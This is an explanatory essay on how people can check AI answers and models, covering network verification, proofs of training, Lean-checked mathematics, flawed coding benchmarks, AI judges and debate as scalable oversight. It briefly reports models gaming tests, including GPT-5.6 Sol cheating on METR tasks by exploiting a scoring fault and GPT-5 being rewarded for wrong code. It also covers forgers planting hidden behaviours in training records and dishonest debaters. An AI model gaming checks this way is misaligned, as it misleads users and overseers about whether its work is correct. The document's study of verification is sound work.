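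1. The pixel x₁ lies between 4.5 and 5.5, and x₂ between 1.5 and 2.5.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 6 and 8, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 2 and 4. Both are positive, so these are also the ranges of h₁ and h₂.
3. The lowest possible h₁ exceeds the highest possible h₂ by 6 − 4 = 2, so the label can't change.

With a distance of 1.2, the same method gives 4.6 − 5.4 = −0.8, which doesn't prove that the label stays the same, even though it can't change. The method combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 3.8, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 6.2, and no image has both values. A better tool keeps the formulas as well as the ranges. As long as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, h₁ − h₂ equals their difference, 2x₂, which is at least 1.6.

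With a distance of 1.9, x₁ − x₂ can be anywhere from −0.8 to 6.8, so h₂ no longer follows a single straight line. The tool can replace h₂ with a straight line that is never below it, which gives h₁ − h₂ ≥ −0.2. This bound is again too low to prove the label safe. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the difference is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is less than x₂, h₂ is zero and the difference is at least 3.2. The difference is positive in both cases, so the label is safe.

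Verifying a network with k units that could each be active or inactive may require checking up to 2ᵏ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding such properties exactly is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every network. In practice, better bounds avoid most of the splitting into cases. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2025, can handle some networks with millions of weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many, and users would want guarantees about far more than small changes to one input. The proofs also have to allow for rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found inputs that changed the labels given by networks certified as safe, because the verification tool had ignored rounding errors.

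Katz and colleagues proved more useful properties of networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One is that the network won't advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can express "directly ahead and approaching" as limits on those numbers.

"The network recognises a pedestrian" can't be stated this way, because a specification would have to define which of all possible grids of pixels show a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, behind parked cars or in animal costumes. Developers train networks on examples because nobody can write that definition. The property about small changes doesn't replace it, since a network that reports a pedestrian in every image has that property for every image, however large ε is. If the network misses a pedestrian,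 a proof that the label won't change shows only that it will miss the same pedestrian in slightly different light. And a pedestrian who moves a step to the left changes many pixels by far more than ε, so the proof doesn't cover the new image.

### Proofs that a model is near the best of its kind

For many tasks, even the best available model makes mistakes, so a customer who buys one can't demand perfection. The customer can instead ask whether the seller's model is close to the best of its kind. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, define a guarantee of this type. Let L(h) be the probability that model h is wrong on a new example, and let H be a fixed class of models. The verifier should accept h only if

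$$L(h)\le \min_{f\in H}L(f)+\varepsilon$$

except with a small probability. This must hold even if the seller is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. The name PAC verification comes from "probably approximately correct", an established definition of successful learning.

An ordinary test set is enough to measure L(h), but finding out how well the best model in H would do is much harder. So if the seller's model is wrong 15 per cent of the time, it might be excellent for its class or very poor.

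For simple classes of models, the seller can supply a certificate that no model in the class does better. For example, a kiosk owner might want to predict from the temperature whether the kiosk will sell out of ice cream. Each model in the class has a threshold temperature t and predicts a sell-out on every day warmer than t. The seller points out that on 15 per cent of all days the temperature was below 20 degrees and the kiosk sold out, and on another 15 per cent it was above 20 degrees and the kiosk didn't sell out. If t is 20 or more, the model is wrong on all the cool days when the kiosk sold out. If t is below 20, it is wrong on all the warm days when the kiosk didn't. Every model in the class is therefore wrong at least 15 per cent of the time. The owner only has to confirm the two percentages on a small random sample of days.

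Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models with d separate thresholds. Learning such a model takes a number of examples at least proportional to d, while verifying one takes a number roughly proportional to √d. For 10,000 thresholds, that means 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The verification guarantee is weaker here, because the accepted model may have up to twice the lowest possible error, plus ε. But they showed that learning to the same looser standard still takes nearly as many examples, so the weaker guarantee doesn't explain the saving. They also constructed a class of models for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning, so a seller's help doesn't always save data.

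*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a protocol for general classes. The seller uses the GKR protocol described earlier to prove that its model fits a random sample at least as well as any other model in the class. This can save the customer from searching the class, but the sample still has to be large enough to represent its source.

All these guarantees require the customer to draw independent examples from the source where the model will be used. If the customer takes all the X-rays from the seller's two hospital systems, a network that identifies the hospital may well pass. The guarantees also depend on the class of models considered. The best model for predicting ice cream sales from temperature can still be useless to a kiosk whose sales depend on school holidays.

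### Models that prove each answer

Even if a model is right on 99 per cent of test examples, a user can't tell from that average whether its answer to a particular input is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore train models to supply each answer with a proof that a hand-written program then checks. This is the idea of a certifying algorithm, except that a trained network produces the certificate.

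In their experiment, a small network found the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The network also supplies two whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The checker confirms that

$$1\times212+(-1)\times159=53$$

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 53. If the network answered 1, which also divides both, no proof would work, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is itself a multiple of 53.

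Amit and colleagues tried several ways of training networks with 6.3 million weights, and tested each network on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

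The checker's guarantee holds for every input and every network, including one trained to deceive it, but the 96 per cent is an average for pairs of numbers drawn in the same way as the test pairs. On other inputs, the network might fail to prove its answers more often, which would make it less useful, but the accepted answers would be just as reliable because the checker would still reject every wrong one.

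This protection requires a specification and a checker that has been proven sound, and each task in the experiment needs its own trained network. Amit and colleagues also proved that training on accepted proofs will eventually produce a network that can prove its answers, but the theorem assumes a simple relationship between the weights and the success rate that doesn't hold for neural networks in general. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can work. They report that training with rewards from a checker, which they proposed in the same paper, has since become common for large language models. The checker for those models is often a set of tests instead of a sound verifier, so a model can be rewarded for wrong code, as GPT-5 was with the contradictory tests.

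### Choosing between two models with two rival provers

For some tasks, even one correct answer is expensive to obtain. To check a predicted protein structure, for example, a laboratory may have to make the protein, purify it and image it with an electron microscope. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a customer who has to choose between two models and can question two powerful provers. At least one prover is honest, but the customer doesn't know which.

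Suppose two models answer yes or no to about a million possible inputs, all equally likely. Model A is wrong on 10 inputs and model B on 30 others. A random test of 18,400 inputs would probably contain at most one of these 40 errors, which is too few to show which model is better. But the models disagree on exactly those 40 inputs, and A is right on 30 of them. If the customer could test the models on 30 random picks from those 40, with repeats allowed, A would almost always get more right than B.

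The provers help the customer find these inputs. The customer picks a random position, say the 17th disagreement in numerical order, and asks for the input. To check the reply, the customer needs to know that there are exactly 16 disagreements before it, without trying hundreds of thousands of inputs. One prover states how many disagreements are in each half of the range. If a count is false, the other prover points to that half, and the first prover must divide it again. For a million inputs, about 20 steps lead to a single input. A lying prover has to make a false claim at every step, and the customer can expose the last one by running both models on that input.

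The customer then asks both provers for the correct answers to the sampled inputs. The first time their answers differ, the customer runs one experiment to find out who is right and trusts that prover from then on. With high probability, the chosen model has an error rate at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε > 0 that the customer picks in advance. If some mistakes matter more than others, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

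This is much more precise than a test set, but it requires strong assumptions. The customer must be able to look up how likely each input is, which is possible for a chosen list of proteins but not for photographs of streets. Canetti and colleagues show that, in general, the provers' running time may also double with every extra bit of input. They give a faster method for models that depend on only a few known parts of the input. If both models learned the same shortcut, they make the same mistakes, and those inputs will never be examined in the comparison.

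### Records that training took place

A developer may also want to prove how a model was trained. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes a proof of inference, which shows that a given model produced an output, from a proof of learning, which shows that a model was trained on certain data with certain settings. For most models, a cryptographic proof of the whole training run would take far too long, so researchers look for evidence that requires less computation.

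In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a system for scientists to verify each other's training runs. A verifier can replay short stretches of training from saved states, as engineers do when they look for faulty chips. Training the model again and comparing the final weights wouldn't work, because two honest runs with different random starting weights end with different final weights.

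1. The scientist publishes a blueprint that fixes the data, the type of network, the settings and the training procedure.
2. During training, the scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves the state at the start and end of each. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a fingerprint that commits to these states.
3. The verifier picks k segments at random, repeats them on the blueprint's data and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones, allowing for rounding.

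If the scientist skipped training for a share s of the segments and made up the records, the fabrication goes undetected with probability at most about

$$(1-s)^k$$

If a tenth of a training run is fabricated and the verifier checks ten segments at random, the chance that it misses every fabricated segment is 35 per cent. In the experiments, between 31 and 47 per cent of such runs passed, depending on the type of network. The highest figure was mostly due to chance, though one run passed because the verifier's tolerance was too loose. Checking 29 segments would reduce the chance of missing the fabrication to below 5 per cent. The system rejected every run in which the attacker had falsified some training labels or reversed some of the adjustments to the weights, because these changes affected every segment.

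Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabrication from statistics about the adjustments at each step, without repeating any of them. No detector they tested did much better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones, because a forger can copy statistics from a genuine part of the run.

The networks in these experiments had at most 500,000 weights. A scientist who tampers with a single segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, would escape detection at least 88 per cent of the time. Other researchers have shown how to forge records for an earlier system of this type with less work than honest training takes. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such attacks, and they point out that the current design doesn't check that the segments join up and lead to the submitted model, so a scientist could train one model and submit another.

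Even a perfect record would show only that the scientist followed the blueprint. Nguyen and colleagues say that the system doesn't verify how the scientist arrived at the blueprint. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about cryptographic proofs of training, noting that a model can perform poorly even if its data and training were flawless. The household could prove that it trained its program correctly on the three receipts and got prices of 3.8 and 7.6. But the record identifies the receipts, so someone who reads them may notice that every order has twice as many bottles as loaves and ask for an order with a different ratio.

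## Deciding whether to accept a single AI answer

A model's test score is an average, so someone with a single answer needs evidence about that answer. Sometimes a machine can provide this evidence by checking the answer directly, as it would check a certificate. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are best suited to this kind of checking, and AI systems now produce them in large numbers.

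### How Lean accepts a proof

The proof assistant Lean, which AI agents used to verify the compression library described earlier, accepts a theorem in four steps.

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from its mathematical library or writing new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof. Lean expands it into a proof term, a complete record of which rule applies to which facts.
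3. Lean's kernel, its small proof checker, confirms that every step follows the rules and that the result is exactly the stated theorem.
4. The user looks for gaps and extra axioms. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that its files contained no "sorry" at all.

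The kernel checks a proof only against particular versions of Lean and its library. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that 222 of 4,898 theorems from a human-written project no longer compiled after being moved to a different version. Anyone who wants to repeat a check therefore needs the original versions.

The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so a person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended theorem. Suppose the household wants to prove that an order never costs less at shop X than at shop Y. This is false, because the second order costs 43 at X and 50 at Y. The household writes the claim in Lean as "the cost at X minus the cost at Y is at least 0", with costs as natural numbers. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 43 − 50 is 0. The formal statement is therefore true for any prices, and Lean will accept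 a very short proof of it.

Even specialists often make errors in formal statements. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), contributors to FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had corrected such errors 511 times by October 2026. The dataset paper also describes 50 statements that were written by hand, reviewed, and then searched for errors by two AI models. The models found mistakes in 11 statements. In another seven cases, they found that the original published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

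The reader also has to check the definitions behind a statement, because a harmless-looking term can contain an extra assumption. There can be many definitions, but the reader may not need to check them all. In an example from *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a theorem about Brownian motion depends on a network of 227 items, and a software tool selects 14 of them for a person to compare with the mathematics.

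*LeanReviewBench* also describes a mismatch between one of OpenAI's manuscripts and its Lean version. The manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, line segments and triangles. The Lean version doesn't require two dimensions, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Leaving out a requirement strengthens a theorem about all objects of some kind, but weakens a theorem that such an object exists. For example, a proof that some number has a property doesn't show that an even number has it.

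### When the formal proof differs from the paper

A formal statement can match the intended theorem while the formal proof differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1$$

The claim is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of it and asked to write that argument in Lean. The faulty proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factorisation instead. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translated proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

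They found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the solutions can blow up, meaning that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. It published both a paper and a Lean proof. One step in the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a known function. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m reach. The two versions of the step are

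$$\text{paper: }\|\varphi\|_m\le C_m\|F\|_{m+4}\qquad\text{Lean: }\|\varphi\|_m\le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}$$

where Cₘ and Kₘ don't depend on F. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so it is a weaker result. In another step, which bounds the effect of pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up has little reason to worry about the difference. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger inequality in other work can't rely on Lean for it and has to check that part of the paper.

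Five physicists accepted a result in November 2026 without fully understanding its proof. OpenAI had asked them to assess a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind the strong and weak nuclear forces, has a sound mathematical basis, which is the first half of a well-known open problem. The written proof has 1,147 pages, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists compared the Lean version with the problem and declared themselves satisfied. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the long proof. Their comparison is a reasonable basis for believing the theorem if they read the statement and its definitions correctly.

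### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with formal Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel did not endorse the findings.

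Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). OpenAI says its own audit found the errors, but Infobae's later *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

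The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this is not an error rate, because mathematicians have read only some of the others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

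A user has much better grounds for accepting some of the results than others. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly compare it with the claim. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. Another manuscript, on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed. An error in either could invalidate it, just as one sign error affected three manuscripts.

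Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *MechAlign* (2026) has since examined 201 main results from the 173 manuscripts with Lean projects. It found some possible discrepancies, which specialists still have to check.

### Code that passes its tests

Software developers usually accept AI-written code because it passes tests. These tests cover only a few inputs and can contain mistakes, so passing them is much weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean proof.

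SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault or missing feature, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. Software developers screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed to solve. The audit found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that would reject correct code.

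In 49 of these problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, and in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests called a new function by a name that appeared only in the original programmer's solution, so a model that fixed the fault but chose another name would fail.

OpenAI selected the 138 problems because models often failed to solve them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other tests were sound, 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, would have faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. When a model passes a test that requires a function name the problem doesn't mention, it may have reproduced the name from its training data, so the pass is weak evidence that it could fix a new fault.

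OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and judged about 30 per cent of its tasks to be broken. If all of those tasks rejected correct code, a perfect programmer would score about 70 per cent.

Tests can also accept wrong code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 faulty solutions that had passed the original tests. A single pass or failure can therefore mislead a developer who relies on it. Reading the failed tests can reveal an unfair requirement, but a passed test gives no hint of the error it missed.

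Some models pass tests by cheating, for example by exploiting a fault in the program that scores them. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which it cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

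The figures differ by a factor of more than 20 because they come from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR has few very long tasks, so reclassifying some runs can shift the curve a lot. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For a user who wants working software, a cheated run is a failure even if it passed the test.

### Trying until an answer passes

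Suppose 30 per cent of a system's answers are right. A checker passes 95 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and 285 of those pass. Another 70 of the 700 wrong answers pass too. The probability that a passed answer is right is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.1}=\frac{285}{355}\approx 80\%$$

The checker has raised the user's confidence from 30 to 80 per cent. But AI systems can easily make many attempts and submit the first one that passes. If a problem is too hard for the system and it makes 20 independent wrong attempts, the probability that at least one passes is

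$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

How much this matters depends on which problems the system gets wrong. If every attempt at every problem has the same 30 per cent chance of being right, the first answer to pass is right 80 per cent of the time, however many attempts came before it. Suppose instead that the system always solves 30 per cent of the problems and never solves the others. After 20 attempts, nearly all of the solvable problems have a right answer that passed, but 88 per cent of the unsolvable ones have a wrong answer that passed. The table shows the share of passed answers that are right in this second case.

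| Attempts allowed | Checker passes 10% of wrong answers | Checker passes 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 51% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 33% | 95.6% |

With 20 attempts and the weaker checker, an answer that passes is barely more likely to be right than an unchecked one. Real systems fall between the two cases, and wrong attempts are rarely independent, because a system may repeat a mistake. A user should still ask how many attempts the system made. The number matters much less for a proof that Lean has accepted, because Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof.

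Wrong results can also accumulate across attempts at different problems. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372. If the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,600 or so, and reviewers had mistakenly accepted 1 per cent of them, about 36 wrong results would have entered the collection. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the list of problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how strictly the company selected the results it published.

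### What expert reviewers catch

Many answers come without a formal proof or a set of tests, so the user has to ask an expert. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted proofs for all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five proofs were probably right and accepted that a proof it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Several others remained under review.

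Experts also miss errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29 per cent. If three reviewers each had an independent 29 per cent chance of noticing an error, all three would miss it 36 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to see, as Knight and Leveson found with programs.

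These reviewers read papers by people, whose mistakes often come with other signs of carelessness. A language model can write a wrong argument as fluently as a right one. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes this as the main difficulty of working with Anthropic's Claude on unsolved problems. Padhi had taken one university course in calculus and could not have reviewed the proofs as an expert would, so he compared results with numbers that others had already established.

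In one case, Claude had reduced a problem to simpler ones in five stages and checked each stage against the one before. Padhi then used the whole chain to calculate five values that were known from another source, and two more that had not been used to build the chain. All seven agreed. Checking each stage only against the previous one could have missed an error shared by all the stages. In another case, a pattern held for five consecutive values and failed at the sixth. Padhi reported his successes himself, so specialists still need to check them.

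### AI systems as judges

An AI judge can read far more answers than an expert can. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which of two replies was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85 per cent of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. This shows that GPT-4's preferences were similar to people's, but not that it could recognise correct answers, since two people may both prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

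On mathematical questions, the same judge failed in 14 of 20 cases. It could often solve the questions by itself, but the answers it was judging misled it. When it first solved each question separately and then compared the answers with its own solution, it failed in only 3 of 20 cases. Newer models judge mathematics much better than GPT-4, but having the judge solve the question first is still a sensible precaution.

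This precaution doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake as the author. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

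A judge can be much less useful when it shares errors with the model it judges. Suppose the checker that passes 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones shares half of the answering model's mistakes and always passes those. It still passes 10 per cent of the other wrong answers, so it passes 55 per cent of all wrong answers. If 300 of 1,000 answers are right, 285 right answers and 385 wrong ones pass, and a passed answer is right only 43 per cent of the time. A developer who tested this judge on another model's mistakes might not notice the problem.

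AI judges can also reject good answers. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician reports asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts. The model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Without the details of its objection, a reader can't tell whether the model found an error or failed to follow a difficult proof.

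Specific criticism is more useful than a verdict. In the audit of 50 formal statements, the AI models pointed to particular faults, and the mathematicians could confirm each one by rereading the statement. Confirming an error is often much easier than finding it. A judge that reports no errors gives weaker evidence, because the user can't see what it missed.

### Debate as an interactive proof

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a systematic way to use such criticism. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge, or a weaker AI system, then decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. The procedure is an interactive proof in which two rival provers try to convince a much less capable verifier.

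Chess shows why this might work. Suppose one debater claims that White can force checkmate within ten moves. A written proof would have to cover every reply by Black, and with 30 replies at each move, that could mean 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, lines of play. Instead, the two debaters can play the game, with the first as White. Perfect play by White forces checkmate within ten moves if the claim is true, and perfect play by Black prevents it if the claim is false. The judge only has to know the rules well enough to recognise checkmate.

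More generally, let V be the judge's decision rule and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the debaters' alternating statements about a question q. The first debater can guarantee a win if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\cdots\;V(q,x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_n)=1$$

In words, one debater can make a first statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the debater has a further statement to make, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The same judge, reading a single argument with no opponent, can settle only questions whose answers have short certificates.

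In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that one prover can also convince a verifier about any problem in this class, using arithmetic like that of the sum-check protocol. The verifier must ask random questions and calculate with polynomials. In a debate, the opponent chooses the challenges, so a person can judge without doing this arithmetic.

The theorem assumes that the judge always applies the decision rule without error, which is a strong assumption for people and for language models. It also assumes that each debater wants to win and plays perfectly. If two copies of the same model share a false belief, it may go unchallenged. Perfect play can also require far more computation than any real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem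 once, even if the dishonest debater has far more.

Human-style arguments are harder to handle, because nobody can write them out as an exact computation. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to pick one step for the judge to examine, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol that gives the honest side a workable strategy, provided that small errors in estimating the truth of individual steps don't change the conclusion much. Arguments that depend on every step being exactly right don't meet this condition.

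Several experiments have measured how much debate helps a judge who lacks information. The figures below are percentages of correct decisions.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues (2018): identify a handwritten digit from six pixels | Small neural network | 59% (random pixels) | 89% |
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*: questions about a story the judge can't read | People | 74% (one adviser, who may be lying) | 84% |
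| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*: the same kind of question | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| The same experiment | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |

The 2023 experiment, in which people also acted as the debaters, has the fairest comparison because judges in both groups heard something about the story. In the 2024 experiment, part of the gain may have come from learning what the story contained. The debaters could also quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judge had a few facts that neither debater could fake.

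Debate helps less when the judge lacks ability rather than information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. On every type of task, debate beat a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. Even at their best, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, so they accepted the wrong answer about one time in eight. Debate can improve a reviewer's decision, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments because neither the debaters nor the judges were perfect.

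### Trusting a process because of its record

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that a scientist can be justified in believing a computer simulation's result without being able to trace how the computer reached it. A weather model, for example, does so many calculations that no person can follow them all. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek base their argument on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

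The scientist still needs evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four kinds:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations
- checks that the results stay much the same when someone changes the model's assumptions
- the history of successes and failures with similar simulations
- the judgement of experts who build and use them

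This argument also applies to neural networks, which are opaque for similar reasons. If a model has answered thousands of questions of one kind and independent checks have shown that 99 per cent of the answers were right, a user has good reason to believe its next answer of that kind. If people had to understand every step before accepting an answer, they would also have to reject most of what they learn from doctors and measuring instruments.

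Critics can object that new tasks fall outside the record. The network that detected pneumonia had an excellent record at two hospital systems but did much worse at a third. Reliabilism has a related difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Any answer belongs to many groups. A proof by OpenAI's model is an answer from that model, a proof in number theory, an unformalised proof, and a solution to a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The model may be very reliable in one of these groups and unreliable in another, and the user can't determine from reliabilism alone which group to choose.

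Durán and Formanek can reply that a record is only one of their four kinds of evidence. A weather model's equations also apply to unusual weather, so meteorologists have some reason to trust the model in new conditions. A language model has no comparable equations for its subject, so its users depend more on its record. The objection is therefore strongest for questions that nobody has answered before, which are the ones people most want an advanced system to answer.

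A model's record of earlier answers can also mislead. It may leave out failures, which is why Sutherland's request for OpenAI's unsolved problems matters, or count answers as successes when nobody checked them. A new version of the model may behave differently from the version that produced the record.

A user with an unfamiliar kind of task can add to the record before relying on it. Before Padhi used a new computational tool on an unsolved problem, he applied it to a problem with a known answer and required the result to match exactly. In one of these trials, he found that a mathematical software library failed on the examples in its own manual, a failure he would otherwise have blamed on the mathematics.
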